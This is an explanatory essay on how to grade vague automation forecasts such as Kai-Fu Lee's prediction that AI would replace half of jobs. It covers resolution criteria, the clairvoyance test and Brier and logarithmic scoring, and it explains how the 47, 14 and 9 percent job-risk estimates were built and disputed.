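# Grading vague automation predictions after the fact

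## What a prediction needs before it can be graded

Predictions about automation usually combine a large number with vague wording. Executives and investors have announced that machines will "replace" half of all jobs. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at "high risk" of computerisation. Grading such a prediction means comparing it with what happened, using rules that would lead two people with the same evidence to the same answer. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria. The organisers of forecasting contests write them before anyone makes a forecast, but someone grading an old remark from a television interview has to write them years later, without the speaker's agreement.

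Kai-Fu Lee's forecast shows the difficulty. Lee is a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China and now heads the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI "will probably replace 50% of human jobs". *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Ma, 2024) reports this remark alongside Lee's later view of it. Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs* reported that on 13 November 2017 Lee predicted AI would replace half of all human jobs within a decade, which puts the deadline in November 2027.

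In March 2024, with three years left, a Fortune interviewer asked Lee whether the forecast still held. "It's actually uncannily accurate," he replied. That month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 158 million payroll jobs, close to a record and roughly ten million more than in late 2017. Unemployment was under 4 percent.

Lee and his critics could both feel vindicated because they were checking different things. Lee's evidence was that generative AI had arrived and that people who once thought him too aggressive now accepted his pace. This is evidence about what machines can do and what informed people expect. A critic who looked at the payroll figures saw no sign that half the jobs were disappearing. The critic had the better evidence about employment so far, but it could not settle the matter because the forecast period had not ended. Lee's reply was weaker than it sounded,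 since wide agreement that a forecast is on schedule is itself a forecast.

### How Lee's wording moved

Lee repeated the prediction often, in several versions that a grader could treat as authoritative. Around the release of his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, that about 50 percent of the world's jobs were "in danger". He called the outcome inevitable, though he said it was "debatable" whether the jobs would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years. The book was more careful. According to a review by AI and Faith, Lee estimated there that AI would be *capable* of automating close to half of US jobs within ten to twenty years, but he expected actual losses to be lower.

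In a January 2019 Council on Foreign Relations lecture, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee cited estimates that AI and automation would displace between 9 and 46 percent of jobs over ten or twelve years. He favoured the higher ones. One of his reasons, which matters for grading, was that most studies imagine one robot replacing one cashier and so miss cases where a new kind of business makes the old one unnecessary. His example was a lending app, funded by his firm, that approves or refuses a loan in about two seconds. If it spreads, loan officers lose their jobs even though no machine took over their tasks one by one.

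The same month, Lee appeared on the American programme 60 Minutes. In the CBS News transcript, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, he predicted that within 15 years automation was "going to displace about 40 percent of the jobs in the world". When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, repeated the figure as a question, Lee answered, "I would say displaceable." He then allowed that it might take 15 years or 25.

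A forecast that jobs will be replaceable is about technology, while a forecast that they will be replaced is about employment. Reisinger (2019), *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, lost this distinction in reporting Lee's forecast, using "could" in the headline but writing in the body that Lee believed robots "will" replace 40 percent of the world's jobs. A grader who relies on a secondhand quotation may therefore be grading the journalist's wording instead of the forecaster's.

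These versions differ in the share (40 to 50 percent), the territory (the United States or the world), and the deadline (2027 to 2048).

### What the claim has to fix

A gradable version of "AI will replace half of jobs" needs six things. The table sets each one against Lee's 2017 wording.

| Element | What Lee supplied | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose jobs | "human jobs" | The whole world's or one country's; the jobs that existed in 2017 or those that exist in 2027 |
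| What event | "replace" | Machines could do the work; machines do the work; the position has gone |
| How much | 50 percent | Half of positions, of occupations, of tasks or of hours worked |
| By when | Within a decade | Little in 2017; a great deal once his later remarks count |
| Against what baseline | Nothing | Employment in 2017, or the employment expected without AI |
| How likely | "probably" | Any probability above one half |

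Speakers omit the baseline more often than any other element, and it can change the answer completely. Suppose a country has 100 million jobs in 2017. Over ten years, machines remove 50 million of them and employers create 55 million others, so employment ends at 105 million. Gross displacement, which counts jobs removed and ignores new ones, is 50 percent, while the net change is a gain of 5 percent. If employment would have reached 110 million without automation, then automation reduced employment by 5 million jobs, or about 4.5 percent, relative to that counterfactual baseline. All three percentages are correct, but a believer can quote the first, a sceptic can quote the second, and an economist would probably want the third.

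Dates cause a different problem. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes an "off-on-timing" defence, in which forecasters say that an event that failed to arrive will still happen eventually. Lee has not needed this defence for his 2017 forecast, because its deadline has yet to pass. But a forecast that calls an event inevitable in 15 or 20 or 30 years already includes the defence, and a grader has to choose which deadline to hold Lee to and give a reason.

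The probability word is hardly more precise. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. "Probably" is narrower, since most readers would put it above 0.5, but the difference between 0.55 and 0.9 still matters a good deal for scoring. In a later talk, *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) contrasted public commentary with forecasting tournaments. He argued that pundits have a sensible motive for leaving out conditions, dates and likelihoods, because the world will surprise them and vagueness protects their standing with the people who already agree with them. Lee may not have been vague on purpose, since people rarely state resolution criteria on live television.

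### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, the discipline of structuring choices under uncertainty, has a simple test of whether an event is defined well enough. Ronald Howard called it the clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988), and forecasters now mostly call it the clairvoyance test. An event passes if someone who could read every future newspaper and measurement could tell whether it occurred without asking what you meant. In his later teaching, Howard made the test stricter by giving the clairvoyant perfect knowledge but no judgment, so an event fails if deciding whether it occurred requires any interpretation.

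If a supermarket installs self-checkout machines and keeps one cashier in six to supervise them, even a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the supermarket could not use Lee's sentence to decide how many cashiers AI had replaced. The other five lost their jobs to machines that need little or no AI, and the sixth has the same title but does different work.

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, give similar examples of failed questions, including "Will the US decline as a world power?" They suggest breaking the big question into several narrow ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. They also ask question writers to define terms, name a published data source, decide edge cases ahead of time and provide a fallback in case the source disappears.

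Lee's claim also has more than one reading, where a reading is a precise meaning that the vague sentence can reasonably bear. The question "Will US payroll employment in November 2027 be at or below half its level of November 2017?" passes the test. So does the question of whether machines can perform half of a listed set of tasks, provided that someone also defines what counts as performing them. The reading that is easiest to check may be one the speaker never held. If the reviewer describes Lee's book correctly, Lee rejects the payroll reading in it.

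Careful wording does not always prevent a dispute either. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear how to settle the bet, because the terms left open what counted as "regularly sell" and what counted as a restaurant. An arbiter had to tighten the terms after the fact. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says question writers can either specify the details at the beginning or state a principle and leave the details to a later procedure. One reader objected that the essay's own requirement for well-specified criteria pushes most questions back towards detailed rules.

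Nobody wrote grading criteria for the automation forecasts of the 2010s when they were made, so the grader has to write them. Someone who does this in 2026 for a claim made in 2017 already knows roughly how the labour market has gone, and can pick the definition of "replace" that gives the verdict they prefer. Contest organisers don't face this temptation; Metaculus, for example, discourages changes to a question once forecasting on it has opened. Writing the criteria before looking up the detailed figures helps a little, but grading every reasonable reading of the claim and publishing all the grades helps more.

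### Tasks, occupations, jobs and the data on them

Much of the confusion over "half of jobs" comes from switching between four units. In telemarketing, for example, reading a sales script to a stranger is a *task*, and so is typing the customer's order into a computer. Telemarketing itself is an *occupation*, a class of jobs made up of similar tasks. A *job* is one position in a call centre, held by one worker. *Employment* is the number of such positions that employers have filled.

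Suppose software takes over half the tasks of a firm's 100 telemarketers. The firm might keep all 100 and have them make twice as many calls, or it might keep only 50. It might also drop the software because people hang up on it. In each case an analyst could have truthfully reported at the outset that the occupation was 50 percent exposed to automation, but no one could have predicted the outcome from that figure alone.

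The US government keeps separate records for each of these units, which is one reason why so much of the research on automation uses American data:

- O*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors, lists the tasks of some 900 occupations, with ratings of how important each task is and how often workers do it. It contains no count of workers.
- The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) supplies the list of occupations and their codes. Telemarketers are 41-9041. Officials revise the list from time to time, merging and splitting categories, so an occupation can appear to shrink because somebody redrew its border.
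- The payroll survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs monthly among employers, counts jobs by industry. It leaves out farm workers and the self-employed, and a person with two payroll jobs appears in it twice.
- The household survey, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, goes to about 60,000 households a month. It counts people, includes the self-employed, and records occupations.

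For detailed counts by occupation, researchers usually turn to another employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. The bureau designed it to provide snapshots and warns against treating it as a smooth series over time. None of these sources records why a job disappeared. A telemarketing job lost to a dialling program looks the same in the data as one lost to a do-not-call law or to a call centre in Manila. Researchers have to argue for the cause separately, and most of the disagreement among economists is about those arguments. Lee was also speaking of the whole world, for which nobody has comparably detailed records.

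### Scoring a forecast that has a probability

Once a claim has a definite outcome and a stated probability, scoring it takes a line of arithmetic. Write *p* for the probability the forecaster gave and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it did not. Someone who always answers 0.5 always scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* uses this version, in which a 90 percent forecast scores 0.02 when right and 1.62 when wrong. Scores from different sources should therefore be compared only after checking which scale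 each one uses.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and because of the minus sign, lower is again better. The forecaster at 0.9 scores 0.105 when right and 2.303 when wrong. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the mistaken forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic score to 4.605. At a probability of exactly 1, a wrong forecast has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. A grader who considers false certainty the worst fault in public forecasting will therefore prefer the logarithmic score, while one who doesn't want a single careless "definitely"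 to dominate a long record will prefer Brier.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a forecaster expects to do best by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*. Her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², and its slope as *p* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The same calculation with the logarithmic score gives the same result.

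Under either score, a single forecast gives little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose the true probability of some kind of event is 0.7, and compare a forecaster who always gives 0.7 with another who always gives 0.6. On the Brier scale, the first does better by an average of 0.01 per question, but on any one question she does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes more than 300 independent questions before her expected lead is twice its standard deviation. The tournament that Tetlock and colleagues describe, which the research arm of the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, averaged scores over more than 200 questions and over time. A prediction about half of all jobs resolves only once, so its score would measure the accuracy of that prediction but would be very weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

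Either formula also needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and there are three established ways to get one for claims about automated jobs. Grading by tasks means listing the work people did when the prediction was made and finding out how much of it machines can now do. Grading by occupations means checking whether the jobs the forecaster marked as vulnerable shrank relative to the rest. Grading by employment means estimating how many jobs automation removed, against a stated baseline, and comparing the total with the number predicted.

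## How the 47, 14 and 9 percent estimates were made

By 2018, published estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation included 47, 14 and 9 percent. All three derive from the same 70 yes-or-no judgements, which a group of researchers made in Oxford in 2013. The estimates differ largely because economists later used those judgements in different ways.

### The 70 labels

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how susceptible each American occupation was to computerisation, meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Economists had mostly divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which do not. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, thought this division no longer marked the limit of what computers could do, because machine learning had begun to handle non-routine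 work such as driving and legal writing. The technology was too new for its effects to show in employment data, so they started from expert opinion.

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's task list and job description in O*NET and gave it a 1 (automatable) or a 0 (not). They asked whether the job's tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, although they allowed for some simplification of the work. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

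In their critique *Behind the headline number*, the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) counted 37 occupations labeled 1 and 33 labeled 0. Dishwashers, cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and loan officers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy, plumbers, waiters and economists got a 0.

### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To label the remaining occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a rule connecting their existing labels to something that O*NET records for every job. They argued that three kinds of work, which they called engineering bottlenecks, would remain hard to automate for a decade or two. The first was perception and manipulation, especially of irregular objects in cluttered places. The second was creative intelligence, where stating what makes a new thing valuable is harder than producing something new. The third was social intelligence. Part of their evidence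 for this was that chat programs still failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in imitating human conversation.

They chose nine O*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks:

- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job requires work in cramped spaces;
- for creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of fine arts;
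- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Eight of the nine characteristics measure the level of ability a job demands. O*NET's examples for manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb (low), packing oranges quickly into crates (medium) and open-heart surgery (high). Coelli and Borland point out that O*NET has 246 such characteristics, and that nobody has explained in detail why these nine are better choices than, say, complex problem-solving or design.

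The rule itself came from a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no label. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and converts the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A logistic regression would compute the score, *f*, as a weighted sum of the nine ratings, so more originality, for example, would always move the score in the same direction. A Gaussian process assumes only that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores, and it estimates from the labelled examples how quickly that similarity fades as ratings diverge. It predicts an unlabelled occupation's score from the labelled ones, giving more weight to those with similar ratings. This allows nonlinear relationships, so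 one rating can matter only when another is high. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones gets a probability close to 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times and averaged the results. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best Gaussian process had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.827 for the simple linear model.

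The AUC of 0.894 shows that the classifier predicted the labellers' opinions well, so the 70 judgements followed a pattern in the nine ratings. If the labellers had shared a mistaken idea about some type of work, the classifier would have learned the mistake and scored well for repeating it on the other half of the labelled occupations. For the same reason, the test gives little support to the authors' claim that slightly changing the set of 70 occupations would hardly alter the results. The test also used only the clearest cases, because the labellers had skipped the occupations they were unsure about. The other 632 were presumably harder.

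Finally, they trained the classifier on all 70 labels and computed a probability for each of 702 occupations, including the 70. They treated the labels as fallible, so the classifier could override a label that didn't fit the pattern in the other data. It did this for waiters, whom the experts had considered safe from automation. Osborne and Frey later presented this as a success for the algorithm in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had since opened. One chain is weak evidence for such a large occupation, and Eatsa later closed its restaurants.

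### How the threshold produces 47 percent

Frey and Osborne called a probability of automation of 0.7 or more high risk and a probability below 0.3 low risk. They matched the 702 occupations to employment in 2010, about 138 million jobs, and added up the jobs in each band. The high-risk band held 47 percent, or roughly 65 million jobs, the medium band 19 percent and the low band 33 percent. They did not weight jobs by probability, so the 47 percent includes every job in the high-risk occupations and none in the others.

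The model's expected share of automatable jobs is therefore the average probability of automation, weighted by employment, not the 47 percent. The three probability bands imply only that this average lies between 39 and 70 percent. The lower bound puts every job at the bottom of its band, and the upper bound puts every job at the top.

Coelli and Borland recalculated the figure with other cut-offs. They counted only employees, which raises it from 47 to 48 percent. They also built two models from the same 70 labels and nine ratings, an ordinary logistic regression and an extended version with squared terms and interactions.

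| Cut-off for high risk | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Logistic regression | Extended logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.70 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

The theory of automation gives no reason to choose a cut-off of 0.7 over 0.5 or 0.9, and a different choice could have turned the same published probabilities into a headline of two-thirds of jobs or of less than a third. The choice of model matters less at the original cut-off, where the three columns are within seven points of one another, than at 0.95, where they are thirty points apart.

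### The case against the labels

Coelli and Borland object most strongly to the hand-labelling, because everything later depends on it. Their best example is accountants and auditors, whom the labellers marked as fully automatable. O*NET lists 17 tasks for this occupation, including interviewing workers to check that the company is obeying the law, conferring with company officials, and judging whether an organisation's activities reflect its objectives. A labeller who had read the list closely could hardly have concluded in 2013 that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of it. Coelli and Borland also cite economists who thought AI would not replace interpretation. Language models have since weakened that part of the objection, but the labellers were supposed to judge the equipment of their own time.

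The wording of the question also meant that labellers had to assume big data would be available, although collecting the data is a large part of the work in many skilled occupations. Labellers marked 13 occupations among managers, professionals and technicians as automatable, and 12 of these have average or above-average O*NET ratings for getting information. The question therefore left out some of their hardest tasks. Frey and Osborne also did not explain how they combined the labellers' opinions, so nobody else can repeat the exercise.

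Coelli and Borland also suspected that technology experts overrate the effect of technology, as surgeons tend to overrate their operations. The computer scientist Toby Walsh tested a similar idea by asking experts in AI and robotics, and a group of non-experts, about the same 70 occupations. The experts marked fewer of them as at risk. That counts against the suspicion, though the survey compared the experts' answers with the public's and not with what later happened. The difference between the groups also means that the labels, and every percentage computed from them, depend on who does the labelling.

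#### Dexterity and the wrong sign

In Frey and Osborne's results, the average rating for manual dexterity is 22 among low-risk occupations and 36 among high-risk ones, even though dexterity is supposed to be a bottleneck that makes automation less likely. Coelli and Borland found that all three ratings for perception and manipulation rise with the predicted probability of automation. The creative and social ratings fall as that probability rises, as expected.

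This is less damaging than it looks, because jobs that require a lot of handiwork tend to require little originality or persuasion. When each rating is compared with the labels separately, the effect of low creativity can look like an effect of dexterity. Coelli and Borland acknowledge that this is the likely reason. When they put all nine ratings into a single regression on the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces both lowered the odds of an automatable label, as the theory implies. Finger dexterity still raised the odds, and so did negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with negotiation being a bottleneck. Seventy occupations are too few to separate the effects of nine overlapping ratings, so none of these coefficients deserves much confidence.

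Coelli and Borland mention a related criticism only in a footnote, but it seems to me more serious. If a single bottleneck is enough to stop automation, then a job that requires a surgeon's dexterity is safe no matter how little creativity it involves. It is unclear whether the classifier could learn such a rule from so few examples.

#### The two humps

Most of the 702 probabilities are near 0 or 1. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline, in which a first wave of automation would affect transport, office work and production, a "technological plateau" would follow, and a later wave would depend on machines acquiring creative and social skills.

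Coelli and Borland think the two humps are much more likely an artefact. The labels were all ones and zeros, split almost evenly, and a logistic curve fitted to such labels tends to give predictions near zero or one. Osborne and Frey answered that the humps reflect the model's confidence, which is justified because it predicted held-out labels mostly correctly. This supports the model's predictions of labels, but not the timeline. A probability of 0.5 means that the two labels are equally likely under the model, and there is no reason why occupations that are hard to classify should be automated at a middling date.

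### How Arntz and colleagues reached 9 percent

The next estimate dropped Frey and Osborne's assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that employers automate tasks, and that workers with the same job title often perform different ones. They pointed out that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks, whose probability of automation Frey and Osborne had put at 98 percent, do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The same is true of only 4 percent of retail salespersons, whose probability was 92 percent.

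The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because contact with people does not always protect a job. Frey and Osborne had already observed that cashiers work face to face with customers, yet self-service technology had replaced much of their work.

To measure differences between workers, Arntz and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks adults what they do at work. The survey posed a difficulty, because its occupation codes were much broader than the 702 Oxford categories, and a single code could cover occupations with very different probabilities. The economists dealt with this in four steps:

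1. They copied each American worker in the survey once for every Oxford probability that his or her broad occupation could carry, and gave the copies equal weights adding up to one.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the probability from the worker's answers about tasks, and also from sex, education, skills, income, industry and the size of the firm.
3. They gave more weight to copies whose Oxford probability was close to the equation's prediction, fitted the equation again, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing.
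4. They applied the finished equation to individual workers in the United States and 20 other countries, and counted those whose predicted probability was at least 0.7.

The count was 9 percent both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied the Oxford probabilities to German occupations had produced 59 percent. Arntz and colleagues fitted their equation to the Oxford probabilities, which were themselves a model's output, and did not use the 70 labels directly. Any error in the labels therefore carries over to the 9 percent estimate.

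In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) reported that accounting for the variety of tasks within occupations lowered the American share from 38 to 9 percent, with everything else held equal. Their comparison started at 38 percent rather than 47, so about nine points of the gap between 47 and 9 percent had gone before they accounted for differences between workers in the same occupation.

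### How the OECD reached 14 percent

In *Automation, skills use and training*, the OECD economists Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) tried to stay closer to the Oxford method. They looked among PIAAC's respondents for workers in the 70 occupations that the experts had labelled, using the Canadian sample because it was the largest and had detailed, four-digit occupation codes. They matched the survey's questions to the Oxford bottlenecks, fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from a worker's answers, and applied it to workers in 32 countries. Unlike Arntz and colleagues, they left sex, age and income out of the regression.

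The 14 percent estimate is the share of jobs with a probability of automation above 0.7, which IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) equates to 66 million workers. Another 32 percent of jobs had a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so 46 percent had a better than even chance of being automatable. That is close to the 47 percent estimate, although the two figures cover different countries and use different cut-offs.

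National figures ranged from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. In a later presentation of the results, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, Quintini (2019) attributed about 70 percent of the differences from Canada to different tasks within the same industry and 30 percent to different mixes of industries. She also warned that the method may overestimate the risk for jobs at the low end. The probable reason is that the survey had no questions about caring for other people, one of the nine Oxford ratings, so the work of nurses and carers looks more automatable than it should.

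Other researchers have found similar numbers. Temizel (2020), in *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, objected that nobody had shown the Canadian data to be the best basis for the model. She tried several countries' data, kept the version that fitted best, and again found 14 percent overall, with 10 percent for the United States. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, applied a similar approach to a survey of employees in the European Union and found about 14 percent at very high risk. This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of survey and country. It is only weak evidence that 14 percent is right, because the studies all derive from the same Oxford work and fit much the same kind of equation.

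### Why the same labels gave such different numbers

Osborne and Frey responded to both lower estimates in April 2018. They accepted that their method ignored differences between workers in one occupation, but thought these differences too small to matter much, since a taxi driver or a cashier does essentially the same job everywhere. They argued that where tasks do vary, employers will simplify them to use a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 worked in different ways on different soils, but nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. Kai-Fu Lee's lending app is a similar example, since it bypassed the loan officer's tasks without copying them.

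Osborne and Frey also criticised Arntz and colleagues for using personal characteristics as inputs. They wrote that the equation makes a female taxi driver with a PhD safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This is a fair objection to reading the result as an explanation, but education may still help with prediction because it carries information about tasks that the survey missed. Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD's share might be higher because its model left out personal variables. I doubt it, because adding predictors usually spreads fitted probabilities further apart, which tends to push more workers above 0.7.

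Frey and Osborne, who made the 47 percent estimate at Oxford, objected to the OECD's 14 percent because their non-linear model predicted held-out labels better than the OECD's linear one, as measured by AUC. But the labels describe whole occupations, and the OECD's model describes individual workers. If jobs within an occupation differ in how automatable they are, the predictions of a model that detects those differences will sometimes differ from the occupation's single label, and its score will fall even when it is right. The comparison is fair only if one assumes, as the Oxford model does, that all jobs in an occupation are equally automatable.

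Osborne and Frey had a stronger objection, that nobody had shown what caused the gap. They asked the OECD to publish how risk was distributed within each occupation, so that readers could see whether, for example, a large share of truck drivers really were not at high risk of automation.

Coelli and Borland, who had no interest in defending the 47 percent estimate, also doubted the 9 percent estimate. They wrote that the difference between the two seems to come mainly from the weakness of the PIAAC survey, not from variety within occupations. PIAAC sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and asks about a limited set of tasks, so it cannot reproduce the large differences in risk between the detailed occupations inside each group.

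Less detailed data can lower the estimated share of workers at high risk even when their jobs are the same. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers hold jobs with a 0.95 probability of automation, and the other 50 hold jobs with a probability of 0.05. An economist who knows every worker's exact occupation counts 50 people at high risk. If she has only survey answers, she might split the workers into two groups of 50 and place 70 percent of them correctly. The riskier-looking group then contains 35 workers at 0.95 and 15 at 0.05, so its average is 0.68. The safer-looking group averages 0.32. Neither group reaches the 0.7 threshold for high risk, so the share at high risk falls from 50 percent to zero, although the average probability across all workers is still 0.5.

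Any prediction from incomplete information pulls the extremes towards the middle in this way, and a count of people above a high cut-off is very sensitive to it. The flattening would also appear if Arntz and colleagues were right that workers in each occupation have a mixture of safe and risky jobs, so the shape of the results is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Nedelkoska and Quintini's OECD study had detailed occupation codes for its Canadian workers and still found only 14 percent, so broad occupation groups cannot fully explain the lower estimates. But its survey questions were a limited substitute for the O*NET ratings, which alone would narrow the spread of the results. There is also good evidence that work under one job title varies between countries. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, estimated exposure to AI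 in 108 countries and found it much lower in poor countries than in rich ones, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. That undermines applying American probabilities to German or Finnish occupations, but it provides little evidence about whether American workers in the same occupation differ enough to explain a drop from 47 to 9 percent.

The 9 percent estimate does not refute the 47 percent estimate. The Oxford estimate probably gives too little weight to how much jobs vary within an occupation, and the survey-based estimates probably count some jobs as safe when the data are too weak to tell. None of the studies measured how much each fault contributes to the gap.

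### What event each number describes

A fourth figure often appears beside these three. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated that technology already demonstrated could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do, but fewer than 5 percent of occupations entirely. McKinsey counted activities, while the other studies counted jobs. If machines could do exactly half the activities in every job, McKinsey's measure would be 50 percent, but no job could be fully automated.

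| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Frey and Osborne | US jobs in 2010 that belonged to occupations with a modelled probability of 0.7 or more of being fully automatable |
| 9% | Arntz and colleagues | Workers in 21 countries whose tasks and personal characteristics predict an Oxford probability of 0.7 or more |
| 14% | Nedelkoska and Quintini | Workers in 32 countries whose tasks predict, with a probability above 0.7, the label "automatable" |
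| About 50% | McKinsey | Paid work activities that existing technology could do if employers adapted it |

None of these events is the loss of a job. Arntz and colleagues warned that their 9 percent figure "must not be equated with actual or expected employment losses", and Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. By 2018 Osborne and Frey were objecting that people had often read an "employment apocalypse" into their estimates, which they had not intended. In 2019 Lee told his audience that automation would displace between 9 and 46 percent of jobs, and the lower end matched the figure that Arntz and colleagues had warned against reading as job losses. Employment can rise even when a high share of jobs is at risk. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) found that it rose between 2012 and 2019 in nearly all the countries it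 covered.

The Oxford event is also hard to grade. Frey and Osborne distinguished the label an expert gives an occupation from whether it is "truly computerisable", and their probabilities refer to the latter. They noted that one could judge this only after the occupation had been computerised, at some indeterminate point in the future. Machines taking over an occupation would count in favour of a high probability, but the question would remain open if people still did the work in 2040, because employers might have had the machines and found the workers cheaper.

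## Grading by tasks: can machines do the work?

To grade a forecast by tasks, the grader lists what workers did at the time of the forecast, tests current machines on that work, and calculates the share they can do. For example, the grader can give a machine a paralegal's work and check the results. Frey and Osborne thought that nobody could tell whether an occupation was truly computerisable until employers had computerised it, but a grader can test machines on its tasks before then.

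The main argument for grading by tasks is that it grades what several forecasters predicted. Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations computers would be able to take over. Lee's 2018 book, according to the AI and Faith review, estimated how many jobs AI would be able to automate. Whether employers then buy the machines depends on wages, interest rates, unions, liability law and customers' tastes, which neither estimate covered.

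Suppose an engineer had forecast in 1960 that airliners would be able to cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound within twenty years. The engineer would have been right, because Concorde was carrying passengers across by 1976, although only British Airways and Air France ever bought it. If the engineer had instead told the public that air travel "will be supersonic", the proper test would have been how many passengers flew supersonic, and the forecast would have failed. "Replace" in Lee's sentence can mean either that machines will be able to do the work or that they will actually take it over, so a task test checks only the first meaning.

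Grading by tasks also has the practical advantage of needing no counterfactual baseline. Someone testing machines on paralegal work does not have to estimate how many paralegals there would have been without AI. They can run the test before the deadline and repeat it every year.

### Setting up the test

The grader first finds the task list that was current at the date of the forecast. The O*NET programme keeps its old releases, so someone grading Lee's 2017 remark can use the tasks that O*NET listed that November. A current list would bias the result. When machines take over a task, O*NET's analysts may eventually drop it from the occupation's description and add others, such as checking the machine's output. The occupation would then look as hard to automate as before, even if machines had taken over half of its original tasks.

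O*NET updates its occupations in batches, so some entries in the frozen 2017 list describe work as people did it years earlier. The list also covers only American jobs, which limits its use for grading a worldwide claim like Lee's.

The grader then has to define "can do." The machine's work might have to match an expert's, match an average employee's, or just satisfy a customer. The machine also has to cost less than the worker, or no employer will be interested. Finally, the grader has to decide how much human checking to allow, since a program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct line by line has not done the lawyer's task.

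Machines seldom succeed every time, so the definition also needs a pass rate. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of abrupt jumps from failure to success on narrow groups of tasks. If AI improves this way, no single date marks when a machine became able to do a task. A grader who requires success half the time will give an earlier date than one who requires it nine times in ten.

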